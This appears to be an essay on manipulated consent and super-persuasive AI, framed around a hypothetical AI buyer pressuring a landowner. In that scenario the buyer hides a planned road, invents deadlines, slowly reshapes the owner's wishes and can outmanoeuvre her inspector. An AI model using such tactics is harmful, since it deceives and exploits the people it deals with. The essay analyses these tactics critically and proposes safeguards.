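A member of the Hare Krishna movement hands a flower to a passing woman and says it is a gift. Once she has taken it, he asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the movement, but she feels bad about walking on with the flower in her hand, so she gives him money. Mandava and Millum call this motivational manipulation, because he gets her to act on a desire that, on reflection, she would reject as a reason for giving. But she knows what he is asking for and where the money will go, and she could walk away. They conclude that her consent is valid and that she could not legitimately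 take the money back after thinking it over.

In the third case, Peter invites his friend John to an expensive restaurant and, when the bill arrives, claims to have forgotten his wallet. John would never have come if he had known Peter was planning this. But he understands the situation when he decides about the bill, and he pays for both of them even though he could pay his half and leave. Mandava and Millum think Peter has wronged John but has not robbed him.

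On this account, a lot of hard selling produces valid contracts. A salesman who arrives with a free gift, stays all afternoon and looks hurt whenever the customer hesitates uses much the same method as the man with the flower. The contract is valid if he told the truth about the product and the customer could have made him leave. It might be valid even if he got into her house by pretending to conduct a survey, since he deceived her about the reason for his visit and not about the purchase.

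Mandava and Millum also accept that consent is invalid if manipulation leaves someone without the capacity to decide. They discuss a vaccine trial in the Gambia, where some mothers said they had enrolled their children because they saw other mothers joining. If researchers arranged for enthusiastic women to speak first to exploit this pressure, the others could still give valid consent. But if the stress made a woman unable to weigh the pros and cons, her consent would be invalid. Hard selling could have the same effect on an exhausted or frightened customer. Bromwich and Millum add that someone who has reason to suspect such a problem must check before relying on the other person's consent. A system that had kept an owner talking until three in the morning would have reason to check.

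The verdict on the flower is easy to accept when the woman has given away some cash. It would be harder to accept if she had signed over her house, though she would have had the same opportunity to refuse. The argument also has a weakness regardless of the stakes. Mandava and Millum test for voluntariness by examining a person's alternatives, because coercion invalidates consent by making those alternatives worse. Motivational manipulation doesn't change the alternatives, so it was almost certain to pass. The test shows that the flower differs from coercion, but not that a person decides voluntarily whenever she has a reasonable alternative.

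### Why a lie invalidates consent

Bromwich and Millum developed their account in response to the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who argued in 2013 that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. On his view, a person hasn't consented to what happens if it has any feature she would have refused to accept. This explains why lies invalidate consent. Anne intended to buy a working bicycle, so she didn't consent to buying a broken one.

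Dougherty considers a difficult case in which Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid but thinks Candace's ignorance excuses her.

Bromwich and Millum think that this view has unacceptable consequences. Dougherty was writing about deception into sex, and they point out that his view would require two near strangers to spend an hour or so looking for facts that might put either of them off. His view also implies that some consent is invalid because the person later regrets it. If a seller who knew all the facts about her land misses the scenery far more than she expected, and would not have sold had she known how this would feel, then she never validly agreed to sell. Conversely, if a seller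 learns that the buyer lied to her and finds that she doesn't mind, then her consent was valid all along.

Bromwich and Millum themselves hold that a lie invalidates consent by giving the liar illegitimate control over the decision. Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online. Or, knowing that he is anxious about refugees, she could pretend to be collecting for refugee children and keep the money. They think she would control him as surely by lying as by threatening, because she knows which fact would make him refuse and lies to hide it. Candace could not have controlled Courtney this way, because she knew no more about the skis than Courtney did. How the person feels later doesn't matter either, since a change of attitude cannot make a past decision less controlled.

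Neil Manson, another critic of Dougherty, thinks that whether a lie invalidates consent depends on how firmly the person would have objected to the truth. Suppose an owner would refuse to sell to a property developer, and a developer tells her he is a farmer. On Manson's view, the lie invalidates her consent only if it would take very different circumstances for her to be willing to sell to a developer. Bromwich and Millum reply that the liar has just as much control over her actual decision when her objection is weak as when it is firm. It would hardly comfort her to learn that she would have sold to him anyway if her circumstances had been slightly different.

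Their explanation makes it harder to defend the verdict on the flower. Dashawn could have kept his money, so Yadira controlled him without taking away his alternatives. The man with the flower also knew what would move the woman, and used it to get money she would otherwise have kept. Millum, who co-wrote both papers, could answer that Dashawn could not resist a lie he didn't know about, whereas we can reasonably expect an adult to walk away from a flower. Bromwich and Millum say that, in judging threats, we should ask what it would be reasonable for the actual person to resist. If we judged sales pressure the same way, we would have to consider how tired or lonely the customer was, as well as whether she could have refused.

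### Whether the target still makes the choice

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate one another has little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she gives two reasons. First, a manipulator does not take away the target's ability to choose, and usually relies on her making her own choice. Second, Buss denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often harmless or even valuable. She thinks people could hardly cultivate romantic love without them.

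Buss can still say that manipulation is often wrong. Mandava and Millum discuss her example of Johannes, who seduces Cordelia in Kierkegaard's *The Seducer's Diary*. Buss thinks Johannes is trying to make Cordelia more capable of autonomous action, but that he wrongs her by preventing her from understanding her situation and from relating to him as an equal, and perhaps by harming her. Mandava and Millum reply that Johannes may respect the autonomy Cordelia will have later, but he disrespects the autonomy she has now. They think he controls choices that ought to be hers by keeping her ignorant and unequal.

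The encyclopedia suggests two further replies. False beliefs make a person less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, so we could count them as reducing her autonomy even if she still makes her own choices. As for romance, a defender of autonomy could say that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would agree to it. In a 2025 paper, Renzo also accepts that the target goes on choosing, but he thinks this is part of what is wrong with manipulation, because the manipulator uses the target's capacity to act for reasons as a means to his own ends.

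Buss is right that the woman with the flower made a choice. But Anne also made a choice when she bought the bicycle, and her consent was invalid. The plot owner's decision to sign therefore cannot establish that the sale was valid.

### Whether manipulation is wrong in itself

Buss allows that manipulation may be wrong for several different reasons. Sophie Gibert goes further and denies that it is ever wrong simply because it is manipulation. In the opening of *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs* 51, no. 4, 2023, reproduced by Soziopolis), she rejects the standard view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences a person's reasoning. She thinks wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right against interference.

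*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) describes several cases that are very close to bargaining. A saleswoman shows a customer suits before ties, so that the high prices of the suits make him willing to pay more for a tie. A negotiator plays on her opponent's ego. Gibert thinks that neither does anything wrong, even though both make the other person reason worse. But a negotiator who brings up sensitive information about a man, so that he is too ashamed to bargain well, does wrong him.

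Parmer doubts that these intuitions are widely shared. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should cooperate openly, and one of them, Jonathan Cohen, discusses doing someone a small favour, as in the flower example, so that he feels indebted when the serious bargaining starts. Parmer also argues that manipulation could be wrong by default and still be permissible in a negotiation. Punching people is wrong by default, but boxers are allowed to punch each other because they have agreed to box. In the same way, people who enter a negotiation may give up their claim against being manipulated in it.

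Gibert objects that they would then have to put up with any manipulation, including the shaming. Parmer answers that giving up one claim leaves the others in place. If I let you into my house, I can't accuse you of trespassing, but I can still complain if you break down the door. Likewise, the man whose past the negotiator digs up can still complain about the invasion of his privacy.

Another difficulty for Gibert, raised by Parmer, is that her account depends on rights but she has no general theory of them. Suppose Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer complains that she seems to have introduced this right because she needed it. The right is still plausible, though, and a true statement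 can violate it.

Gibert explains why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong, but her view does not determine which deals are valid. Still, if Gibert is right, an owner who claims that the buyer wronged her would have to say which of her rights it infringed, not just show that it made her reasoning worse.

### Valid consent that leaves something owing

David Enoch's *Flawed Consent*, a short description of a research project, describes flaws that leave consent "less than fully normatively valid", whereas the discussion so far has treated consent as either valid or invalid. Enoch points out that saying "I hereby consent" is neither necessary nor sufficient, since people can consent tacitly and can say the words without validly consenting. Flawed consent is a particular problem for liberals, who rely on consent to explain how people can be partial authors of their own lives. They need an account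 of flawed consent that still allows ordinary consent to explain this.

Renzo offers one way to make sense of a partly valid sale, which is a puzzling idea because the buyer either owns the plot or doesn't. He distinguishes full-blooded consent from defective consent, which still waives the right but leaves the other party with a duty to apologise, make amends, pay compensation or at least explain himself. In one of his examples, a father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. He doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks the son doesn't steal the money but still wrongs his father by trying to take it without asking.

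The defect Renzo describes is in the person who receives the consent, a son who pays no attention to whether his father is willing. A manipulative buyer, by contrast, waits for the owner's signature and may follow her state of mind closely. Applying Renzo's distinction to manipulation therefore requires a new kind of defect, in which the buyer cares whether the owner agrees but not whether she uses her own judgement in agreeing. One could then hold that the buyer owns the plot but still owes her something, such as part of the 30,000 or a chance to cancel. For many hard sales, this seems more reasonable than saying that nothing changed hands or that nobody has grounds for complaint. But this view needs a reason to treat pressure as a defect in consent rather than only a separate wrong.

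### Wrongness, freedom and validity in the plot sale

People who object to the sale of the plot may mean that the buyer wronged the owner, that she did not consent freely, or that the plot is still hers. The table applies the accounts of Mandava and Millum and of Bromwich and Millum to versions B and C, with some variations in what the buyer knows or says.

| What the buyer does | Did it wrong her? | Was her consent free? | Does the sale stand? |
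|---|---|---|---|
| B: leaves out the road and says it has listed everything that matters | Yes | No | No |
| B: leaves out the road but says openly that it is arguing its own side | Disputed | Partly | Probably |
| B, changed: shares everything it knows and has never heard of the road | No | Yes | Yes |
| C: makes a low offer and sets a deadline that it will keep | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| C: makes a low offer and invents a deadline | Yes | No, if the deadline decided it | No, if the deadline decided it |

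In version B, the buyer's silence about the road can deceive the owner. Bromwich and Millum say that withholding a decisive fact is deception when the silence implies something false. Their example is a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one. The buyer does the same thing if it claims to have listed everything relevant but leaves out the road. It knows that the owner would hold out for more if she heard about the road.

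An open adversary implies much less by its silence. In medical research, the person seeking consent must disclose anything she has good reason to think might decide the matter, but buyers don't usually owe sellers as much. Parmer describes, but does not endorse, a possible justification from the courtroom. If lawyers had to disclose evidence that damaged their case, they would investigate less, so the court might end up with less evidence overall. Similarly, buyers might not find out about planned roads if they had to tell sellers about them. However, the courtroom argument depends on both sides being able to investigate, and the owner may not be able to.

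If the buyer has never heard of the road, it cannot use the owner's ignorance to control her, so the sale is valid. Dougherty would have to disagree, because the owner never intended to sell a more valuable plot for 70,000.

In version C, the validity of the owner's consent depends on whether the deadline is real. An invented deadline is a lie about the offer, and if she would otherwise have waited and refused, it invalidates her consent just as Bill's lie invalidated Anne's. But an AI buyer can easily make its deadlines real, since it decides when to withdraw the offer. It could then put her under the same pressure without lying, and on Mandava and Millum's account her consent would be valid.

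The low opening offer is harder to classify. Mandava and Millum quote a definition of deception as intentionally giving someone evidence for a belief that one knows to be false. If the buyer means the owner to take its offer as evidence that the plot is worth very little, this comes close to deception and may invalidate her consent. If the offer lowers her estimate without her treating it as evidence, it has no obvious place in their classification, because it is neither a lie nor an appeal to a passing desire. Gibert would probably see nothing wrong with it either way, since the saleswoman uses the suits in much the same way.

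Consent can also be invalid when the buyer is blameless, as when an owner is delirious but seems well. A buyer might be justified in manipulating an owner, though Mandava and Millum would require a good enough outcome and no better way to achieve it. Their example is the dull olive packaging that Australia required for cigarettes to put young people off smoking. A lie that got an owner to sign away her land might also be justified if it saved a village from flooding, but her consent would still be invalid. Anyone defending the taking of her land would have to appeal to the emergency.

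Suppose the buyer in version C keeps to its deadline, and a month later the owner again names 100,000 as her price. Her change of mind is some evidence that the countdown determined the price more than her own judgement did. On Mandava and Millum's account, changing her mind does not entitle her to take back the plot, just as the woman with the flower cannot reclaim her money. But the buyer has still wronged her, and it may owe her the time to reconsider, which the countdown took away.

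## Whether anyone can freely agree with a persuader who almost always succeeds

A buyer that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might still make an owner a good offer. Suppose it tells her everything relevant, sets no deadline and pays well, and she signs. The usual complaints about manipulated consent don't apply to this sale. A sceptic could still object that the buyer would have persuaded her to sign however bad the offer was.

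### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's reasoning has four steps:

1. A yes is free only if it depends on the merits of the deal, so that the person would have refused a bad enough one.
2. If a persuader could have won her yes whatever the merits, her yes does not depend on them.
3. A persuader who almost always succeeds could have won her yes whatever the merits.
4. So nobody who says yes to such a persuader says it freely.

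The claim that free agreement depends on a deal's merits needs refining, because people often freely make bad deals. A grandmother who sells her house to her grandson for a tenth of its value may know exactly what she is doing. The sceptic can reply that a deal's merits depend on what the person cares about. The grandmother cares more about her grandson than about the price, and she would refuse if she learned that he planned to gamble the house away.

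Free consent also can't require someone to refuse every bad deal, since nobody is that discerning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, an article on the view that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, describes a more realistic standard that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for moral responsibility. In their example, Matilda is enjoying a waltz and would not stop for $100, but would for $1,000. She responds to reasons well enough if larger sums and similar incentives would also stop her, even if she would keep waltzing after hearing that her mother was hurt. She does not respond well enough if she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001. By the same standard, an owner agrees freely only if she would turn down a sensible range of bad offers, though she might still accept some.

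The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested failed to win over about half of the people who began by disagreeing. The sceptic's argument about persuaders who almost always succeed therefore applies, for now, only to hypothetical persuaders that are much stronger.

### A power the persuader does not use

Harry Frankfurt published the best-known reply to arguments of this kind in 1969, though he was writing about blame. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling of his example, Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons. He could not have done otherwise, but he seems fully responsible because Black never intervened.

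The example carries over to sales. Suppose Black wants Jones's house and has a device that would make Jones sell it. Jones, who knows nothing about this, puts the house on the market because he wants to live by the sea, and Black pays the asking price. Black may have wronged Jones by preparing the device, but it would be odd to say that the house still belongs to Jones because of a device Black never switched on.

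Unlike Black, who does nothing, an AI buyer persuades. Frankfurt's reply therefore covers only the methods that the buyer holds back. Fischer's account helps to separate these from the methods it uses. He leaves out the idle intervener and asks whether the process that actually produced the decision would have produced a different one if the person had had different reasons.

Suppose the owner sells because of the true flood survey in version A, and the buyer had tricks ready in case the survey didn't persuade her. Without those tricks, she would have kept the plot if the survey had shown dry ground, so her decision responded to the merits. Now suppose she sells because of the polished argument in version E, and the polish would have persuaded her just as well if the argument had been unsound. Even without the buyer's other tricks, the same method would have persuaded her to accept a bad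 deal. An irresistible persuader can therefore get free agreement, as long as the method it uses would have failed if the deal had been bad.

This answer depends on how we describe the process. The encyclopedia points out that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way of saying when two processes are the same. The owner's decision passes if the process is "reading a flood survey", but fails if it is "talking to this buyer until she agrees", because the buyer would have moved on to its tricks. The narrower description seems better, since no trick influenced the actual sale, but the theory gives no basis for choosing it.

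Neil Levy raises a more fundamental objection in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*. He imagines an intervener who stands ready to help someone do a thing she could not do alone. If this helper's presence can affect what she is able to do even while the helper is idle, he argues, we have no principled reason to ignore the presence of an idle Black. Cova, in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, replies that one can argue from Frankfurt's cases directly or indirectly, and that the direct argument survives Levy's objection. Levy's view also has the awkward implication that the owner would become less able to decide for herself as soon as an irresistible buyer took an interest in her plot, before it had spoken to her.

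### The perfect teacher

A persuader who almost always succeeds might still have failed if the deal had been bad. A geometry teacher who proves Pythagoras' theorem convinces nearly every student who follows the proof. If she tried to prove a false claim, some of them would find the gap. Her persuasion is truth-sensitive, meaning it would tend to fail if the conclusion were false. Students who follow her proof of Pythagoras' theorem cannot help agreeing with it, but she has not taken away their freedom.

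Susan Wolf's theory of free will, which the encyclopedia also describes, explains why. For Wolf, free will is the ability to act in accord with what is true and good. Someone who cannot help acting this way lacks only the ability to act irrationally, which would not make her any freer. But blaming someone who cannot help acting badly would be unreasonable. If we extend this to bargaining, an owner who cannot resist a persuader agrees freely when the deal is good but not when it is bad.

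Wolf's theory is harder to apply to deals than to theorems. Whether 70,000 is a good price for the plot depends partly on how much the owner wants to keep it, so there may be no right answer for the persuader to lead her to. The theory works best for the parts of a bargain that are matters of fact, such as the risk of flooding.

A second teacher could convince her students of anything, but she is honest and argues only for truths. Her students end up with true beliefs, as the geometry students do, but only because of what she chooses to teach. If she made a mistake, they would believe it too. Their agreement could still be free if they had good grounds for trusting her, just as a patient can freely follow the advice of a surgeon with a good record. A landowner has much weaker grounds for trusting a company that wants her land.

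### What being convinced tells the listener

The sceptic can still argue that, even if some irresistible persuaders are like the geometry teacher, the owner cannot tell whether she is facing one, since she would feel equally convinced either way.

Suppose that 30% of the deals sellers offer a woman are good for her. An ordinary seller convinces her 60% of the time when the deal is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. Out of 100 deals, he convinces her to take 18 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so 56% of the deals she finds convincing are good (18 of 32). Her being convinced is therefore some evidence that a deal is good, because the chance was only 30% before he spoke.

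A much stronger seller convinces her 99% of the time when the deal is good and 95% of the time when it is bad. She now finds about 96 of the 100 deals convincing, and about 30 of those are good. A convincing deal therefore has a 31% chance of being good, barely above the 30% chance it had before she listened. In general, if a seller convinces her with probability *g* when the deal is good and *b* when it is bad, the chance that a convincing deal is good is 0.3*g* / (0.3*g* + 0.7*b*).

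| Seller | Convinces her if the deal is good | Convinces her if the deal is bad | Chance that a convincing deal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong, but often fails with bad deals | 99% | 33% | 56% |
| Almost irresistible | 99% | 95% | 31% |
| Like the geometry teacher | 99% | 1% | 98% |

Only the ratio of *g* to *b* matters, so a seller's strength is harmful only when it lets him succeed with bad deals. Suppose the woman is equally likely to be facing the almost irresistible seller or the one who resembles the geometry teacher, and both bring the same mix of deals. A deal that convinces her then has a 47% chance of being good. Being convinced should also make her suspect that she is talking to the almost irresistible seller, because he convinces her about three times as often as the other one, who fails with nearly all the bad deals.

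*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, applies a similar worry to argument in general. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and argues that problems in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. It says the main harm would be "pervasive undercutting defeat". An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason to think it is red, but you have not learned it is white. Similarly, the almost irresistible seller leaves the woman roughly where she started, at 31%.

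On this view, if persuasive AI arguments were everywhere and many were unsound, a listener who could not check them would have less reason to believe the sound ones, which would hurt honest persuaders too. Both of the article's predictions matter here, because a system that was equally persuasive but reliably truthful would be more like the geometry teacher.

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, is less worried about persuasive power. He argues that people are good at looking for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, which may limit how persuasive any AI can become. He relied on experiments in which AI mostly did about as well as people. AI has since beaten expert debaters, which counts against his estimate of its persuasive power but doesn't show that it will become irresistible. He sees no general reason to trust arguments from AI less than arguments from humans, who also lie and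 make mistakes.

But another of McKenna's points supports the sceptic. He compares AI persuaders to the sophists of ancient Greece, whom he calls arguers for hire. A chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong, or the opposite, depending on what someone asks for. If a seller can find a good-sounding argument for any conclusion, the owner learns very little from its having found one for this sale. Similarly, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) found that the language models they studied could sway both participants and audiences in debates, but could not show that they understood the quality of an argument or whether it had supporting premises.

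None of this proves that the owner's agreement is unfree. She may be responding to the merits without being able to tell, just as a student can learn from a good teacher without being able to rule out that the teacher is a fraud. The calculation also assumes that being convinced is her only evidence, though she may be able to check some of the argument herself. But if she cannot check any of it and signs only because she feels convinced, the seller's choice of what to argue for influences the outcome more than her own judgement does.

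### When the persuader changes what someone wants

The friendship in version D makes it unclear what a good deal would be, because 70,000 is too little by the owner's old wishes but generous by her new ones.

Frankfurt holds that someone acts of her own free will if she acts on the desire that she wants to act on. If two addicts cannot resist a drug, the one who embraces her craving takes it freely, but the one who hates her craving does not. The owner now wants to sell and is glad that she does, so on this theory she sells freely.

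On this theory, it does not matter where her desires came from. The encyclopedia compares freedom, on such theories, to weight or shape, which an object has at a given moment whatever its past. Other philosophers compare freedom to being a sunburn, because a burn that looks exactly like a sunburn is one only if the sun caused it. Their main example is Beth, the academic whose dean had her brainwashed into almost a psychological duplicate of a colleague, Ann. When Beth acts on her new values, she does not seem to act as freely as Ann does.

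Frankfurt kept his view when critics raised such cases. In 2002 he wrote that even if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what she then chose. He argued that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it makes no difference whether these are natural forces or another person's designs.

Theories that consider history have to say which histories are acceptable. Ishtiyaque Haji requires that a person's values be her own, meaning that she acquired them in a way that helped her to assess them and left her free not to act on them. A child whose parents beat her into being sweet does not have such values. By this standard, the details of version D matter a great deal. The buyer might have asked the owner what the land meant to her and remained just as friendly when she talked about keeping it. Or it might have trained her, by praising her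 whenever she talked about leaving and going quiet whenever she talked about staying.

These theories deal more easily with sudden changes like Beth's than with slow ones. Fischer and Ravizza also require a suitable history, but critics object that a manipulator could bring about the process of reflection through which someone comes to take responsibility for her actions. An AI with months to work could easily try this. It could encourage the owner to write down her reasons for moving, talk to her family and sleep on the decision, having already predicted what she would decide. Her history would then look much like that of someone who had made up her own mind.

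Derk Pereboom uses a series of gradually changing cases to argue for a more radical conclusion. He describes four men who each commit murder. Manipulators control the first man's decisions by stimulating his brain, and they program the second in advance. The third grows up under strict indoctrination, and the fourth has an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any man and the next, and concludes that none of them is free. If he is right and earlier causes also determine everything in our world, nobody sells anything freely, and the owner has no special complaint about the AI. Anyone who thinks that ordinary sales are free but that Beth is not must find a relevant difference somewhere in the series.

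In version D, the party that changed the owner's wishes also profits from the change. This matters for consent even if it does not matter for blame. Suppose she had instead sold the plot to a neighbour who knew nothing about the AI. Her wishes would have had the same history, but it would seem harsh to take the plot away from him. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) discusses a similar situation, in which one person forces another to agree to something with a third. Everyone would agree that the consent was invalid if the coercer were the one receiving it. Some philosophers think an outsider who receives it can have fully valid consent, but Bajaj and Tomlin argue that it is only partly valid. Their view suggests that the owner's consent could be more valid when given to the neighbour than when given to the AI.

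In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales considers the reverse case, in which people shape an AI's desires so that it serves them willingly. He argues that if AIs one day matter morally and have desires, shaping them this way would impair their autonomy, which would be a reason against doing it, though other reasons could outweigh it. If it is objectionable to give a new being desires that suit us, it seems at least as objectionable to replace desires that someone already has.

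### What might make the agreement free

The calculation shows that a protection for the owner makes being convinced more informative only if it stops a larger share of the bad deals than of the good ones.

**Consent in advance.** A smoker might hire a persuader to talk him out of wanting cigarettes. If it works, someone else's skill has changed what he wants, but he asked for this while he could still judge for himself. An owner could also agree to let an AI try to change her mind about her land. She would have to agree before it started persuading her, since otherwise its persuasion would have produced that agreement too. She should also fix the subject and an end date, because a right to withdraw gives little protection against a persuader that can talk her out of using it. Even then, she would have agreed only to listen, not to sell. She could protect herself by ruling out any price below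 100,000, but this would stop her from acting on the flood survey in version A.

Giving the owner an AI adviser as able as the seller does not automatically help her. Suppose the adviser argues against every deal so forcefully that it halves the almost irresistible seller's success rates for both good and bad deals. She then turns down about half of each, and a deal she finds convincing still has a 31% chance of being good. If the adviser is better at attacking bad deals, so that the seller convinces her of 90% of the good ones and only 20% of the bad ones, that chance rises to 66%.

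Nobody knows whether a debate between two very persuasive AIs would work this way. The post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the concern that neither system may be able to catch the other's lies. It adds that persuasion may often work by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, which may not involve any lies.

Equal access also leaves the suppliers with a lot of power. Hackenburg and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, point out that companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This fits McKenna's main worry that the few companies able to build such systems could dominate the supply of arguments. The owner's adviser and the buyer might even run on the same company's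 model.

A waiting period works best against influences that fade, such as the countdown in version C. The buyer must leave the owner alone while she waits, or it will have more time to persuade her. But waiting would not help her check the argument in version E, and it would not bring back her old wishes in version D.

A surveyor chosen by the owner can confirm a real flood risk and reject an invented one, so his report depends on whether the risk is real, whereas her own conviction may not. Checking an argument involves more than looking for false statements. A reader's comment on a Forethought newsletter suggests tracing where claims come from, identifying the evidence and reasoning behind them, and collecting the best arguments on both sides. That would give the owner a chance of finding the planned road in version B.

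Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may encourage some of this. De Wynter and Yuan found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. But if the owner just becomes more suspicious of everything, she will reject good deals along with bad ones. She also can't learn from a surveyor how much she ought to want her land.

### Yes, no, or only under safeguards

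Those who answer yes can point out that persuasion does not stop being rational because it often succeeds. The definition that McKenna takes from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas requires the listener to change her mind because she recognises some of the reasons she hears, but it doesn't limit how many listeners may do so. There is also some evidence that AI persuades in roughly this way. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* reports that when researchers told models to try various strategies, giving facts and evidence was the most persuasive. But the information might be one-sided or false, and experiments have found that AI can also talk people into wrong answers.

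Those who answer no can start from a different definition of persuasion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, count an influence as persuasion only if the person can in principle resist it, so a literally irresistible influence would not be persuasion. But resistance only has to be possible in principle. The owner in version E could resist an unsound argument with enough time and help, even if she never would in practice.

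There is a political argument that nobody can freely agree with such a persuader, and it does not depend on definitions. *Friendly AI will still be our master*, by Robert Sparrow, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in your choices without regard to your interests. On this view, a kind master who never uses that power is still a master, and Sparrow compares people living under a friendly superintelligence to the pets of kind owners. If irresistible persuasion counts as interference, then Jones is unfree after all, even though Black never uses his device.

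Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* quotes a reply from the philosopher Morgan Luck. He thinks that if such domination is bad, it is not because it reduces our freedom, as long as the dominant agent tries to give us as much freedom as possible. An AI buyer that wants land for itself does not obviously fit that description. Sparrow's argument, though, concerns a person's standing over time, not a single decision. It gives us a strong reason not to let anyone hold such power unchecked, but Jones's decision to sell his house may still have been free.

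These arguments best support the answer "only under safeguards". Frankfurt's cases and the geometry teacher show that a person can freely agree with a persuader who almost never fails. The calculation shows why neither she nor anyone else should conclude from her signature that she agreed freely. The safeguards should therefore make her answer depend on the merits of the deal, and they should be stricter when she could lose more or cannot undo it. They need to be in place before the persuasion starts, particularly if it might change what she wants, because afterwards she may no longer see a reason to ask for them.

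The persuader's side should be mainly responsible for providing its success rates for good and bad deals. The owner meets the buyer only once, so she cannot find out how often it persuades people to accept bad deals. The company that runs it could find out by testing it on deals that independent experts had already judged, and could then publish both rates. If the owner saw that the buyer succeeded with 99% of good deals and 95% of bad ones, she would know to have the offer checked however convinced she felt.

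## Economic models of steering rational and biased buyers

A company that published how often its persuader succeeds with good deals and with bad ones would still choose those rates to suit itself. Economists have worked out what a seller would choose when facing a buyer who never reasons badly, and have also modelled markets in which some buyers make mistakes. These models show what would follow if people behaved in certain ways, but they don't measure how people actually behave. Most are about a seller who gets a buyer to pay too much, but the same reasoning applies to an AI buyer that gets an owner to accept too little.

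### A buyer who makes no mistakes

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can steer someone who is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the persuader is trying to do. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to win as many convictions as possible from a judge. The same analysis applies to a seller persuading a buyer.

An asset is worth 100 to a buyer with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The price is 50. Since the asset is worth only 30 on average, she will refuse it unless she learns more. The seller offers to have it tested, and he chooses the test. A perfect test would pass all the good assets and no others. She would then buy 30% of the time and gain 50 on each purchase, an average of 15 per asset offered.

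The seller does better with a test that passes every good asset and 3/7 of the bad ones. Out of 100 assets, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. An asset that passes has an even chance of being good, so it is worth 50 on average, which equals the price. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that someone who is indifferent does what the persuader wants, so the buyer takes all 60 assets, paying 3,000 for 3,000 worth of value. Her expected gain is 0, the same as if she had never spoken to the seller, and he sells twice as often as he would with a perfect test.

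Nobody has lied to the buyer. She knows how the test works, that 70% of the assets are worthless, and that the seller designed the test to sell as many as he could. She also can't complain that he pushed her into bad odds, because if he let one more bad asset through, fewer than half of those that passed would be good and she would refuse them all. The trick works because she only decides whether to buy. A perfect test would make her much surer than she needs to be that an asset was good, so the seller can let some bad ones pass and she will still buy.

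In terms of the earlier calculation, this seller convinces her to accept 100% of the good deals and 43% of the bad ones. Published success rates would therefore protect her from losing money on average, but he could still take everything she might have gained.

This result rests on the strong assumption that the seller commits to a test before he knows its outcome and then reports that outcome truthfully. If he could test an asset in private and announce that it had passed, the buyer would have no reason to believe him, and he would sell nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a weaker condition is enough: the seller may withhold some of what he learns, as long as the buyer knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he tells her. Drug trials come close to meeting this condition because researchers have to register the design before they enrol any patients. Trial versions of software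 also come close because customers can see for themselves how well the program works. An AI seller could meet the condition if outsiders could test the exact system that talks to customers.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with such a buyer would gain the seller more. She buys only when an asset is at least as likely to be good as bad, and only 30 in every 100 assets are good, so she will buy at most 60 of them. Even a superhuman persuader could not sell her more than that or make her lose money on average. This limit holds only if she draws the right conclusion from everything she hears, which no human buyer does.

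### When rationality is not enough

The buyer might try to recover some of the gain by checking the assets herself. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little more information, gathered after a pass, would make her better off. Suppose she hires an inspector who never rejects a good asset and recognises a third of the bad ones that pass the seller's test. She then buys 50 assets, 30 of them good, and pays 2,500 for assets worth 3,000.

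But a seller who knows about the buyer's inspector can loosen his test so that 45 bad assets pass instead of 30. The inspector catches 15 of them, leaving the buyer with 30 good and 30 bad assets, as before. The inspector helps only if the seller cannot adjust to him, perhaps because the seller had to choose his test first or doesn't know what the inspector can detect. Likewise, a landowner's surveyor would not help against an AI buyer that could predict what the surveyor would miss.

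A group of rational people can do even worse than a rational individual. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) describe a politician who chooses what voters will learn about a proposal and leaves all of them worse off. In a hypothetical case with the same structure, three villagers vote on whether an AI should manage their common land. They know that one of them would gain 150 and the other two would each lose 100, but not who would gain. Each expects to lose about 17, so all three oppose the change.

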